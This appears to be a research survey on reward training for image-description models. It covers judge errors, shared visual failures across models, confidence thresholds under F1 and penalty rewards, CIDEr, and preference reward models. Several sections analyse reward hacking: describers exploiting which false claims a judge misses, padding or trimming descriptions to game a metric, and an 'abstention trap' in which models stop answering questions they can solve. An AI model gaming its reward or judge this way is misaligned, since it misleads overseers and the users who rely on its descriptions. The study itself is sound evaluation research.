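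A small calculation shows how this can distort a comparison. Let p be the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims that the judge flags, and f the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

of all claims. Suppose p is 10% and f is 5%. If the judge catches 80% of false claims, it flags 12.5% of all claims. If training makes the errors subtler, so that the judge catches only 60%, it flags 10.5%. The hallucination rate seems to have fallen by a sixth, while the describer is exactly as wrong as before.

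### One model as author, judge and examiner

The risk is greatest when one model does several jobs. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the describer learned to imitate captions that Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote for two million images. Gemini also wrote the reference captions for reward training, judged the descriptions during that training, and graded the results on the 160 test images.

Suppose Gemini mistakes a certain kind of vase for a kettle. The describer learns this mistake from Gemini's captions. The judge makes the same mistake during reward training and again in the final test, so neither stage detects the describer's error.

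Human reference captions for the test images protect the count of omissions from the judge's errors in reading the image better than they protect the count of hallucinations. If a human caption mentions a cat and the description doesn't, the judge can record a missing fact without having to find the cat in the image. But if the description mentions a kettle that isn't in the human caption, the judge checks the image and again detects a kettle that isn't there.

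The study's use of GPT-5.2 for grading is a further safeguard, since that model had no part in the training. The VCap study has a looser overlap between grading and training, in that the judge that listed the alleged errors belongs to the same Qwen3-VL family as the model VCap was trained from. People then checked those alleged errors but were not asked to look for others the judge had missed.

### Mistakes that describers and judges share

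Using a judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes, and its visual mistakes are often the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but 73% of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%), and describers do badly on the same kinds of detail.

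The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when several models failed in a group, they tended to fail on the same variant. In one spatial group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while few models failed the other three variants.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. All eight models failed on 16% of them, with three tries each. If the models failed independently, their individual scores would put this figure below 2%, and this overlap in failures is the result that matters for judging. On counting questions, all eight failed on 61.8%. These rates describe an earlier set of models than the paper's final one, and both benchmarks deliberately kept questions that models had got wrong, so the rates do not apply to ordinary descriptions.

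In one example, a comic-style bubble contains the word "cirto". Four models from four companies all read it as "Grito" ("shout"), three times out of three, apparently because one expects a shout in such a bubble. If one of them wrote "Grito" in a description, any of the other three would probably accept it as correct.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, sorted 8,573 failures by 25 models into eleven causes. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the models that failed did so for the same reason. The tasks require inference as well as perception, but perception accounted for 53% of the failures.

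Letting the judge reason for longer may not help much. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. If extra reasoning adds so little to perception, a person still has to check counts, directions and small text against the image.

### Comparing a describer before and after training

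Drift is the change in the factual content of a model's descriptions of the same images from before to after reward training. To measure it, researchers need the version saved immediately before reward training began, which is often not the public model that the project started from. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, for example, the public Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 66.9 on five question-answering tests. Its average fell to 58.2 after it learned to imitate Gemini's captions, then rose to 63.5 after reward training with one version of the reward. Reward training made up more than half of the loss, but comparing only the first and last figures would suggest that it had done damage.

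Both versions should describe the same images, which neither has seen in training, with the same prompt and sampling settings. *ClaimDiff-RL* trained with a simple request to describe the image in detail, but its test prompt asked for 200 to 300 words. A word limit makes the comparison fairer, but it can hide a change in how much the describer writes without one. Testing with both prompts would show whether this has happened.

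A before-and-after difference doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because any further training on the same images might have had a similar effect. Ruling this out requires a second run with the same starting model, images and settings but a different reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* compares its rewards this way, and Lu and colleagues retrained their description model with one part of the reward removed at a time. Two runs can also differ by chance, so researchers should ideally repeat each one with a different random seed. Testing at several points during training also helps, because a single test at the best step would not reveal a later decline. The *ClaimDiff-RL* comparison uses the models from step 200 because performance declined after that.

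The results should include counts as well as ratios, because the ratio is the better guide to how far a reader can trust any one sentence, while the count is closer to how many false statements the reader will have read in total. In the VCap study, people confirmed 494 inconsistencies for VCap and 442 for Seed 2.0 Pro, but VCap's descriptions were three times as long. VCap therefore had about 0.7 confirmed inconsistencies per 1,000 words, compared with about 1.8 for Seed 2.0 Pro.

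Researchers can also compare the two versions at equal length, in three ways. They can cut the longer text off after, say, 200 words, but this keeps the opening, where describers tend to put the most obvious content, and discards later details, which may be less reliable. Asking both versions for 200 words avoids this problem but tests a different task from the one the describer was trained on. Researchers can also compare only the images for which the two descriptions are already about equally long, but these may be unusually simple scenes. If all three comparisons favor the same version, length is unlikely to explain the result.

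The judge should have had no part in the training, should preferably come from a different model family, and should not be told which version wrote which description. If hallucinations per description fall by 0.6 when scored by the training judge but by only 0.1 when scored by an outside judge, most of the apparent gain is probably specific to the training judge. Kelly and colleagues ran a similar check. They had used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the wrong answers in their study by cause, but it was also one of the models under test, so they repeated the classification with Gemini 4 Carbon, which assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

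People should then check a random sample of claims from both versions, including claims that the judge accepted. Only the accepted ones can show how many errors it misses. With separate estimates of s and f for each version, the earlier formula can be turned around to give the true share of false claims:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example above, this gives 10% both before and after training, so the false improvement disappears. The estimates of s and f also have sampling error, which makes the corrected figure less precise than the raw one.

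The last part of the test is a control in which both versions receive a blank image. Any details they still describe must come from the prompt and from patterns learned in training. If the trained version describes more of them, its descriptions may have become less dependent on the image. Guo and colleagues used a similar control for question answering. Without the image or video, the best model's score dropped from 53.6% to 6.6%, so guessing accounted for very little of the original score. The same control can be used to test judges, since a judge that still accepts kettles and stoves when the image is blank is relying on what sounds plausible.

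### How small a change a test can detect

Let dᵢ be the number of false claims in the description of image i after training minus the number before. The average of these differences over n images estimates the change, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

average ± 1.96 · σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences. With 160 images and an assumed σ of 2, the margin is 1.96 × 2 / √160, or about 0.31 claims per description.

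This margin depends on using the same images for both versions. Suppose the counts before and after each have a standard deviation of 2 and correlate at 0.5, because cluttered scenes produce more errors in either version. The standard deviation of the differences is then √(4 + 4 − 4), or 2. Using a separate set of 160 images for each version would remove the correlation, which would raise the figure under the root to 8 and the margin to 0.44.

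Some published differences are smaller than this margin. Two versions of the *ClaimDiff-RL* reward that differ only in how heavily they penalize serious errors led to 1.60 and 1.32 hallucinations per description. If the standard deviation σ is about 2, the difference of 0.28 could be due to the choice of images. The margin would be 0.18 with 500 images, as in the VCap study, and 0.1 with about 1,540 images.

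The relevant sample size is the number of images, because errors in one description tend to occur together. A test with 160 images and 20 claims per description does not have 3,200 independent observations. Sampling several descriptions per image reduces the noise from randomness in the describer's output, but researchers should average the scores for each image before calculating the confidence interval.

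Testing on more images does not correct the error from a judge whose accuracy changes with training. Removing the reference caption changed the hallucination count by 0.55, well over the margin of 0.31, and a larger test would only have measured that change more precisely.

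## When a reward pays for guessing and when it pays for silence

A model describing an image is often unsure of a detail. A shape on the stove may be a kettle or a saucepan, and the model can mention a kettle or leave it out. Training favors whichever choice gets the higher average reward, which we can calculate with simple arithmetic for most kinds of reward. The resulting confidence thresholds hold for an ideal model that maximizes its average reward, but they only partly match the results of experiments with trained models.

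### The price of a false claim

Suppose that each true claim adds g to the reward, each false claim subtracts c, and an omission changes nothing. If the kettle is there with probability p, mentioning it changes the reward on average by

p·g − (1 − p)·c,

so mentioning it pays when

p > c / (g + c).

If the penalty for a false claim equals the reward for a true one, the threshold is 0.5. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold is 0.8, and a model that is 70% sure it sees the kettle will score higher on average by leaving it out. The model doesn't have to calculate this, because training makes it mention kettles more often for the kinds of images where doing so has been rewarded. So p is the share of images with a kettle among those that look alike to the model.

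CaptionQA's threshold of 0.30 for questions with four options is a special case, with g = 0.70 and c = 0.30.

A penalty for omissions lowers the threshold. If leaving out a real kettle reduces the reward by m, mentioning one gives a higher expected reward than silence when p > c / (g + m + c). With c = 4g and m = 3g, the threshold falls from 0.8 back to 0.5. A model can also avoid risk by being vague. "Something metal on the stove" is more likely to be true than "a kettle", so if a judge credits each as one claim, the vaguer wording gets a higher average reward whatever the penalty.

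A fixed penalty also gives the model only one confidence threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out for language models that answer questions. TruthRL, one method for such models, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and *TIAR* (2026) derives a threshold of 0.5 from these rewards. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. By the same logic, an image-description model needs different penalties for different types of claim if it should be 95% sure before it states a medication dose but only 60% sure before it names a flower.

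### Rewarding only correctness or only completeness

If the reward is the share of claims that are true, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average of the claims already there. Suppose a claim about the stove has a 99% chance of being true, one about the sink 95%, and one about the cups 90%. Mentioning only the stove gives an expected reward of 0.99. Adding the sink lowers it to 0.97, and adding the cups lowers it to 0.95, so the description with the highest expected reward contains only the claim most likely to be true.

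In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn that a model rewarded only for not naming objects absent from the image can exploit the reward by mentioning fewer objects. They therefore based their reward on F1.

A reward for completeness alone has the opposite effect. With eight reference facts, a claim that matches one of them with probability p adds p/8 to the reward on average, and a false claim does not lower the reward. The best strategy is therefore to state everything that has any chance of being true, even if the claims contradict each other, such as calling the same cups red in one sentence and blue in the next.

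*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested both one-sided rewards on a model that describes videos. Training on precision alone gave a precision of 43.1 and a recall of 34.6, while training on recall alone gave 36.4 and 39.9. As expected, each model did better on the measure it was trained for, but neither came close to making only one safe claim or guessing endlessly. Training on the paper's full reward, which includes both measures, gave a precision of 48.2, higher than training on precision alone. If the precision-only model had reached its optimum, no other reward could have produced a higher score on the same measure, so either its training stopped well short of that optimum or the benchmark measures precision differently from the reward.

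### The same incentive in question answering

A completeness reward resembles an exam that gives a point for each right answer and deducts nothing for wrong ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such grading helps hallucinations persist in language models. Because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model's best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

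They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the earlier formula solved for the penalty. A threshold of 0.9, for example, requires a penalty of 9 points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with stated thresholds on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing. The models had already been trained, so these results don't show what they would have learned from training with those penalties.

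The argument carries over to image descriptions with two differences. First, a model describing an image abstains by leaving something out, which a blind reader has no way to notice, whereas "I don't know" is visible to the reader. Second, a description makes many claims at once. The 2025 paper's framework counts any response with at least one falsehood as an error, although the paper acknowledges that considering the number of errors would be natural for longer texts.

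### F1 and claims that are probably false

Developers who want both correctness and completeness often turn to F1. If T of a description's N claims are true, and each true claim matches one of R reference facts, the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness simplifies to

F1 = 2T / (N + R).

Without its two false claims, the kitchen description makes four true claims against eight reference facts and scores 8/12, or 0.667. Adding a kettle that is there with probability p gives an average of

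(8 + 2p) / 13,

which is higher than 8/12 once p exceeds one third. At p = 0.4 the expected score rises to 0.677, so F1 pays for mentioning a kettle that is more likely absent than present. (This keeps the number of reference facts at eight. If a real kettle would be a ninth, the threshold is 0.34.)

In general, a new claim raises F1 if its probability of being correct exceeds half the current score. Similarly, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the best possible set of claims includes every claim with a probability of at least F/2, where F is the highest F1 that any rule can achieve. Since F1 is at most 1, this threshold never exceeds 0.5, whereas a fixed penalty can set the threshold at 0.8 or 0.95.

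The result requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that 40% of the claims the model considers 40% likely are true. It also assumes that the distribution of the model's scores is known. It is exact for one F1 computed over a large batch of claims, but only approximate for a single description. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) adds that if the model only ranks claims in the right order of probability, some cutoff is still optimal, but it is no longer F/2 and has to be found by trying values on data.

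The F1 threshold also depends on the best F1 the model can achieve on the image. If that is 0.9 on a sharp photograph, adding a claim raises the expected reward when the claim's probability of being correct is above 0.45. If it is 0.4 on a blurred photograph, the threshold falls to 0.2. The reward therefore encourages the most guessing on the images the model is least able to describe accurately, including the blurred photographs that blind users often take.

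Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information should say yes to everything to maximize its expected F1. Suppose a kitchen is too dark to make out and contains two of ten equally likely objects, so each has a 20% chance of being there. Naming one object gives an expected F1 of 0.13, while naming all ten gives 0.33, even though eight of them are absent.

Giving correctness more weight can raise the threshold. F0.5, a common variant that does this, equals 1.25·T / (N + 0.25·R). For the same four true claims, its threshold for adding the kettle is two thirds instead of one third.

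### How the KL penalty softens the threshold

The thresholds so far ignore the KL penalty, which discourages the trained model from moving away from its starting point. In the standard objective, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the best possible result:

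π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward for description y of image x, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring description, or shares it among those that tie.

If the rest of the description receives the same reward whether or not a detail is mentioned, the formula multiplies the odds of mentioning that detail by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the average reward the mention adds. Suppose the starting model mentions a kettle in 10% of its descriptions, or odds of 1 to 9, and the mention adds 0.3 on average. At β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by exp(3), or about 20, and the kettle appears in 69% of descriptions. It would appear in only 13% at β = 1, and in 99.5% at β = 0.04.

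With g = c = 1, mentioning a kettle that is really there 65% of the time has exactly this average gain of 0.3. If the kettle is there only 35% of the time, mentioning it has an average loss of 0.3, and at β = 0.1 the describer's mentions drop to 0.6% of descriptions. At the threshold of 50%, the average gain is zero, and the describer still mentions the kettle in 10% of descriptions, as it did before training.

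F1 gives the model much less incentive to make any one guess. Mentioning the kettle, which had a 40% chance of being there, added only 0.010 to the expected score. That would raise its mentions from 10% to 11% at β = 0.1, or to 46% at β = 0.005. The penalty also preserves omissions. If the starting model mentions the cat in one description out of a thousand, a gain of 0.3 at β = 0.1 raises this to only about 2%.

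Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO's optimum follows a different formula, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group and because its penalty is in effect a KL divergence in the reverse direction. They calculate that at the common setting of β = 0.04, the reward may largely outweigh the starting model's preferences. Removing the division and using the ordinary KL divergence would restore the exponential formula.

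### Where training departs from the arithmetic

Dividing by the spread can also change the threshold. Suppose one description in a group of four mentions the kettle and the other three earn identical rewards. The lone description's advantage is +1.73 if the kettle is real and −1.73 if it isn't, whatever g and c are. A penalty four times the gain should set the threshold at 0.8, but in such groups it is 0.5. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect for question answering when a model rarely answers. In image description the rewards usually differ for other reasons too, which reduces the distortion.

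Judge errors can shift the threshold even further. Let s again be the share of false claims that the judge flags and f the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. If every unflagged claim earns g and every flagged one costs c, stating a claim pays when

p > (s − g/(g + c)) / (s − f).

If the judge catches 60% of false claims (s) and wrongly flags 5% of true ones (f), the threshold for making a claim falls from 0.5 to 0.18 when the gain and penalty are equal. When the penalty is four times the gain, the threshold falls only from 0.8 to 0.73. With equal gains and penalties, a judge that catches less than half of all false claims makes every claim raise the expected reward, however unlikely the claim is to be true. These figures assume that the judge misses errors at random. A describer could earn even more reward by learning which kinds of false claims the judge tends to miss.

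Claims also depend on one another. If there is a 40% chance that an image contains a kettle, and a 90% chance that the kettle is metal if it is there, then "the kettle is metal" has a 36% chance of being true. Stating both that there is a kettle and that it is metal raises the expected F1 score, but there is a 60% chance that both claims are false. Errors therefore cluster, and a reader who trusts specific detail may find the two claims together more convincing than the first alone.

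Poor calibration is another problem. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it seems 90% sure, it will state claims that a threshold of 0.8 should exclude. Reward training can correct this where it covers similar images, but it can also make calibration worse. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

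Training may never reach the behavior that earns the most reward, because it can reinforce only what the model writes. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), raising the reward for "I don't know" took one small model from almost never abstaining to always abstaining on multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning alone failed on open-ended questions because the models rarely answered "I don't know" during training.

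Training can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining then always scores above the group's average, and the model may stop answering before it has found the answers it could get right. Che and colleagues observed a similar collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could still solve. The KL penalty did not prevent this, because its pull back toward the starting model fades as the chance of answering approaches zero. Both experiments used models with an explicit option to abstain. An image describer has no single option of this kind, though it could learn to write less in general.

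## Rewards for resembling human captions

The first widely used rewards for image descriptions measured how closely a description's wording overlapped with captions that people had written for the same picture. They did not depend on the image itself. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) proposed the most common formula, CIDEr, as a way to evaluate image descriptions. Rennie and colleagues then used it as the reward for self-critical training. They also tried other overlap measures as rewards, but only CIDEr raised all four of the measures they tracked by a wide margin. Training on METEOR, one of the others, lowered the CIDEr score from 90.9 to 80.5.

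### How CIDEr works

CIDEr splits the description and each human caption into n-grams, which here are sequences of one to four consecutive words. Each n-gram gets a weight:

weight = (its share of the n-grams in the text) × log(number of images / number of images whose captions contain it)

The word "a" appears in the captions of nearly every image, so its weight is close to zero, while "kettle" gets a high weight. The weights turn each text into a list of numbers, g. For n-grams of length n, the score of description c against m human captions s₁ to sₘ is the average cosine similarity:

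CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σ g(c)·g(sⱼ) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(sⱼ)‖)

The final score is the average over the four lengths.

To test CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues showed people three sentences, without the picture, and asked which of two was more similar to the third. With 48 human captions per image, CIDEr agreed with people's choice in 84% of pairs. The test therefore showed that CIDEr recognizes typical human wording, but it did not check whether the captions described the image accurately.

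The same paper predicted that developers would game the measure, for example by repeating likely words, and proposed a version that is harder to game, called CIDEr-D. It limits the credit for repetition and multiplies the score by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length, in words, between the generated caption and a human one. It also multiplies the score by 10, and papers usually report the result times 100, so scores can exceed 100. When Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr-D, fragments such as "with a" still accounted for most of the gains in score until they counted the end-of-sentence marker as a word.

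### Why a false object can raise the score

Take a simplified case with single words only, one human caption and equal weights for all content words. If k of a description's n content words match the caption, its score is proportional to k/√n. Adding a word that matches with probability p raises the expected score when

p > k·(√((n + 1)/n) − 1).

The threshold is 0.46 if all three words of a description match, but 0.24 if only two of four match. As with F1, the threshold for guessing is lower when the description is already poor.

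Here, however, p is the probability that a person wrote the word, rather than the probability that the object is in the image. If an image shows a cat in a kitchen but no human caption mentions it, naming the cat lowers the reward as much as naming a kettle that isn't there, provided the two words are equally rare.

A description can also earn credit for the words around a false object. In Rohrbach and colleagues' example of the woman on the phone, the description with the invented bench scored 87, while another model's "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 54. Only four n-grams contain "bench" because it is the last word, while "sitting", "sitting on" and "sitting on a" can all match if people wrote that she was sitting. Length can also affect the score. If the human captions have twelve words, an eight-word description loses 20% of its CIDEr-D score, while a twelve-word one has no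 length penalty.

Rohrbach and colleagues also blocked one describer from writing the names of absent objects. For a picture of a bed with no cat, its original description, "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", scored 69.7 on CIDEr. The replacement, "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it", scored 52.5. These are selected examples, and on average descriptions without false objects do score higher on CIDEr. The correlation is weak, at 0.26 for a simple describer called FC and 0.19 for a better one called TopDown.

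### The 2018 comparison

The same study compared five captioning models before and after self-critical training on CIDEr. The models were tiny by current standards. Each combined an image-recognition network with a small recurrent network that wrote captions of about nine words. FC received the image once, as a single vector, while LRCN received it again at every word. The other three could weight different regions of the image, and one of these, TopDown-BB, took its regions from an object detector.

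| Describer | CIDEr | Descriptions with a false object | Mentioned objects that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% | 12.6% → 12.9% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% | 11.0% → 10.1% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% | 7.9% → 8.4% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% | 6.1% → 8.8% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% | 5.9% → 6.9% |

CIDEr rose for all five models, but the share of descriptions with a false object rose for only three. With 5,000 test images, the margin of error for the difference between two shares is about 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, or somewhat less because both versions described the same images. The increases for TopDown and TopDown-BB are well above this margin, but the decrease for FC could be due to chance.

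TopDown's increase came partly from naming more objects, but mostly from a higher error rate per object. Dividing the share of descriptions with a false object by the share of objects that are false gives a rough count of objects per description, which rose from 1.38 to 1.55. At the old error rate of 6.1% per object, about 9.5% of descriptions would have contained a false object after this rise, but the actual figure was 13.6%.

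Adversarial training had the opposite effect on another describer in the study, which was trained against a second network that learned to tell machine descriptions from human ones. Its CIDEr score was much lower than after ordinary training (79.3 against 100.4), but fewer of its descriptions had a false object (8.2% against 10.7%). Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that invented objects make machine descriptions easier to recognize. People had rated the two versions' descriptions as similar in quality, despite the 21-point difference in CIDEr.

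### The replications

*Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) repeated the comparison with two captioning models, UpDown (the same design as TopDown-BB) and AoA. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models pretrained on at least 6.5 million image-text pairs. All these results are for the same MSCOCO test images.

| Study | Describer | CIDEr | Descriptions with a false object |
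|---|---|---|---|
| Biten and colleagues | UpDown | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1% → 11.9% |
| Biten and colleagues | AoA | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1% → 9.6% |
| Dai and colleagues | OSCAR Base | 117.6 → 134.2 | 13.0% → 13.5% |
| Dai and colleagues | VinVL Base | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0% → 10.9% |
| Dai and colleagues | VinVL Large | 130.8 → 140.9 | 10.5% → 10.6% |
| Dai and colleagues | OFA Large | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9% → 8.1% |

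Five of the six shares rose, but only UpDown's increase is clearly larger than the margin of error. VinVL Base's CIDEr score rose by 11.1 points, and its share of descriptions with a false object rose by 0.9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The effect on familiar kinds of images is therefore mostly small, and for OFA it may be reversed.

The increase in false objects after reward training is much larger on unfamiliar images. Dai and colleagues also tested the models on NoCaps, a set of photographs that includes kinds of objects missing from the MSCOCO captions. VinVL Base put a false object in 21.2% of its NoCaps descriptions before reward training and in 32.1% afterward. OFA's share rose from 10.2% to 12.4%, although it had fallen on MSCOCO. Both models' CIDEr scores also rose on NoCaps, so a developer who tracked only CIDEr would have seen improvement. In one example, VinVL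 correctly described a waste container "with a face painted on it" before the training, but afterward described it "with a picture of a dog on it".

### What could explain the increase

One possible explanation is beam search, which Rohrbach and colleagues used to generate the descriptions. It extends several candidate sentences in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. After self-critical training, Att2In put a false object in 12.2% of descriptions with five candidates and 10.8% with one. The ordinary version's rate was also 10.8% with five candidates, and the paper reports that ordinary models did worse with fewer, so Att2In's increase would have disappeared without beam search. UpDown's would have remained, because Biten and colleagues found an increase of 1.8 points without beam search, close to the 2.1 points for TopDown-BB with it.

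Rohrbach and colleagues hypothesize that CIDEr doesn't penalize false objects enough. The scores for the bench and the imaginary cat support this. So do the results of Nguyen and colleagues, whose reward counts objects directly and cut hallucinated objects by up to 41% on MSCOCO and 29% on another dataset. But they used a different and much larger model, so the comparison with CIDEr is indirect. A lenient reward also can't be the whole explanation, because only some of the models trained with the same formula got worse.

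The third explanation is that reward training strengthens habits of language. Rohrbach and colleagues tested for such habits with two measures. For image consistency, they trained a classifier to predict objects from the picture alone and recorded the probability it gave to each object the describer named. For language consistency, they trained a small language model on captions without pictures and recorded how highly it ranked the same word, given the words before it. In one example, a describer wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The classifier's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top prediction was "fork". The error therefore seems to come from a habit of language rather than a misreading of the picture.

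They applied the tests to versions of TopDown with parts removed. The versions that hallucinated more made errors to which the language model also gave a high probability, and those that hallucinated less made errors closer to the classifier's. The dining table was the most frequent false object for nearly all the captioning models in the study, often after "sitting" or "on top of". But the researchers did not run the tests on the same model before and after self-critical training, so their results link hallucination to learned word patterns in general but do not show that the CIDEr reward strengthened them.

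An experiment by Biten and colleagues comes closer to separating the explanations. They kept the CIDEr reward but also gave the describers a list of the objects in the image. With lists from an object detector, reward training no longer raised UpDown's share of descriptions with a false object (6.4% before, 5.9% after), though AoA's still rose from 7.1% to 7.8%. With correct lists, UpDown's share fell from 4.5% to 3.5% and AoA's hardly changed. The reward was equally lenient throughout, so for UpDown the harm depended on how accurate its information about the picture was. This fits the arithmetic above, since a describer that recognizes the objects can match human captions by naming them, while one that doesn't has to guess what people would typically write. That guessing would also explain the large increase on NoCaps.

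Rennie and colleagues formed a more favorable impression of reward training when they tested it on pictures of objects in odd places. Their models that weight image regions became more accurate after the training. One correctly described a boat beside a building, where the version without reward training had mentioned a blue umbrella. However, they examined only a handful of pictures, and their FC models failed on them. For a picture of a red car in water, one FC model's top caption was "a person on a boat in the water" before reward training and "a man riding a boat in the water" after it. The model also became more confident in this mistake, with the typical probability it gave each word rising from about 43% to 88%.

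An experiment could separate the two explanations by training the same captioning model twice from the same starting point, once on CIDEr and once on CIDEr with a penalty for false objects, then running the consistency tests on the starting model and both trained versions. If the penalty removed the increase in false objects, CIDEr's leniency toward them would be the main cause. If the increase remained and language consistency rose in both runs, language habits would be the better explanation.

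### From nine words to a hundred

The numbers from these studies do not carry over to current models, which write much longer descriptions, and CIDEr barely works at that length. *The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) scored three short-caption models against detailed human captions. When the human captions averaged 136 words, all three models scored 0.00, and even a model trained to write detailed descriptions scored only 2.23. The paper attributes the low scores to the growing number of n-grams that can fail to match. CIDEr-D also penalizes differences in length, so a description 30 words shorter than the human caption keeps less than 0.001% of its score. CIDEr would be nearly useless as a reward for such long descriptions. GRPO divides differences in reward by their standard deviation, so it would amplify tiny differences and reinforce whichever description happened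 to share a phrase with the human caption.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2019) used CIDEr for longer texts in *Convolutional Auto-encoding of Sentence Topics for Image Paragraph Generation*, training on human paragraphs that averaged 67.5 words. They were concerned that rewarding resemblance alone leads to generic text and invented objects, so they added a second reward for mentioning the objects that the human paragraph mentions. The second reward encourages completeness but doesn't penalize invented objects.

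CIDEr was still a common reward in 2025 and 2026 for small models that write one sentence. *SuperCap* (2025) treats CIDEr optimization as an important training stage, and *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) calls it standard practice. Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, replaced the self-critical algorithm with GRPO and kept CIDEr as the reward. GRPO raised the CIDEr score from 84.3 to 100.0, compared with 97.6 for the self-critical method. All of the paper's measures compare descriptions with human captions, so they don't show whether GRPO changed the number of false objects.

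Larger captioning models still often train against reference captions, but a strong model may now write those captions. For *BalCapRL* (2026), GPT-5-mini rewrote the captions of about 90,000 images. A reward that only compares texts would give the captioning model credit for repeating GPT-5-mini's mistakes. Lu and colleagues use a reward that takes both the image and the reference caption as input, so it can use the image to check claims that appear in both captions.

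## Rewards from overall ratings and preferences

CIDEr compares texts without using the image, so it can reward typical wording that is false. An alternative is to use a model that takes both the image and the description as input and returns one score for the whole text. Developers can train such a reward model on people's choices between descriptions, or they can prompt an existing vision-language model to give a score. The score can reflect any kind of error, including kinds that no formula covers, but it doesn't show which claim raised or lowered it.

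### Reward models trained on human comparisons

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, brought this method from text-only chatbots to a vision-language model. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they called the result LLaVA-RLHF, after the open model LLaVA that they started from. For about $3,000, crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers about images. They chose the answer with fewer hallucinations or, if there was no difference, the more helpful one. A reward model with the same design as LLaVA, but with a single number r as its output, then learned to reproduce these choices by minimizing

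L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model that CapArena uses for its rankings. If the preferred answer's reward is one unit higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it is one unit lower, the loss is 1.31.

Each preference applies to a whole description. If someone prefers "A stove, a sink and a cat" to "A stove, a sink, two blue cups and a kettle", the choice doesn't show whether the reason was the blue cups, the kettle, the missing cat or the length. A reward model could fit this choice by giving longer descriptions lower scores.

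In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations and that the model being trained learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers. They therefore gave the reward model extra facts about each image, such as five human-written captions, and added penalties for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. They used GPT-4 to grade answers on two benchmarks. LLaVA-Bench measures general quality, and MMHal-Bench scores 96 answers from 0 to 6 with an emphasis on hallucination.

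| Training | Size of reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| RLHF | 7 billion parameters | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| RLHF | 13 billion parameters | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with extra facts and penalties | 13 billion parameters | 94.1 | 2.1 |

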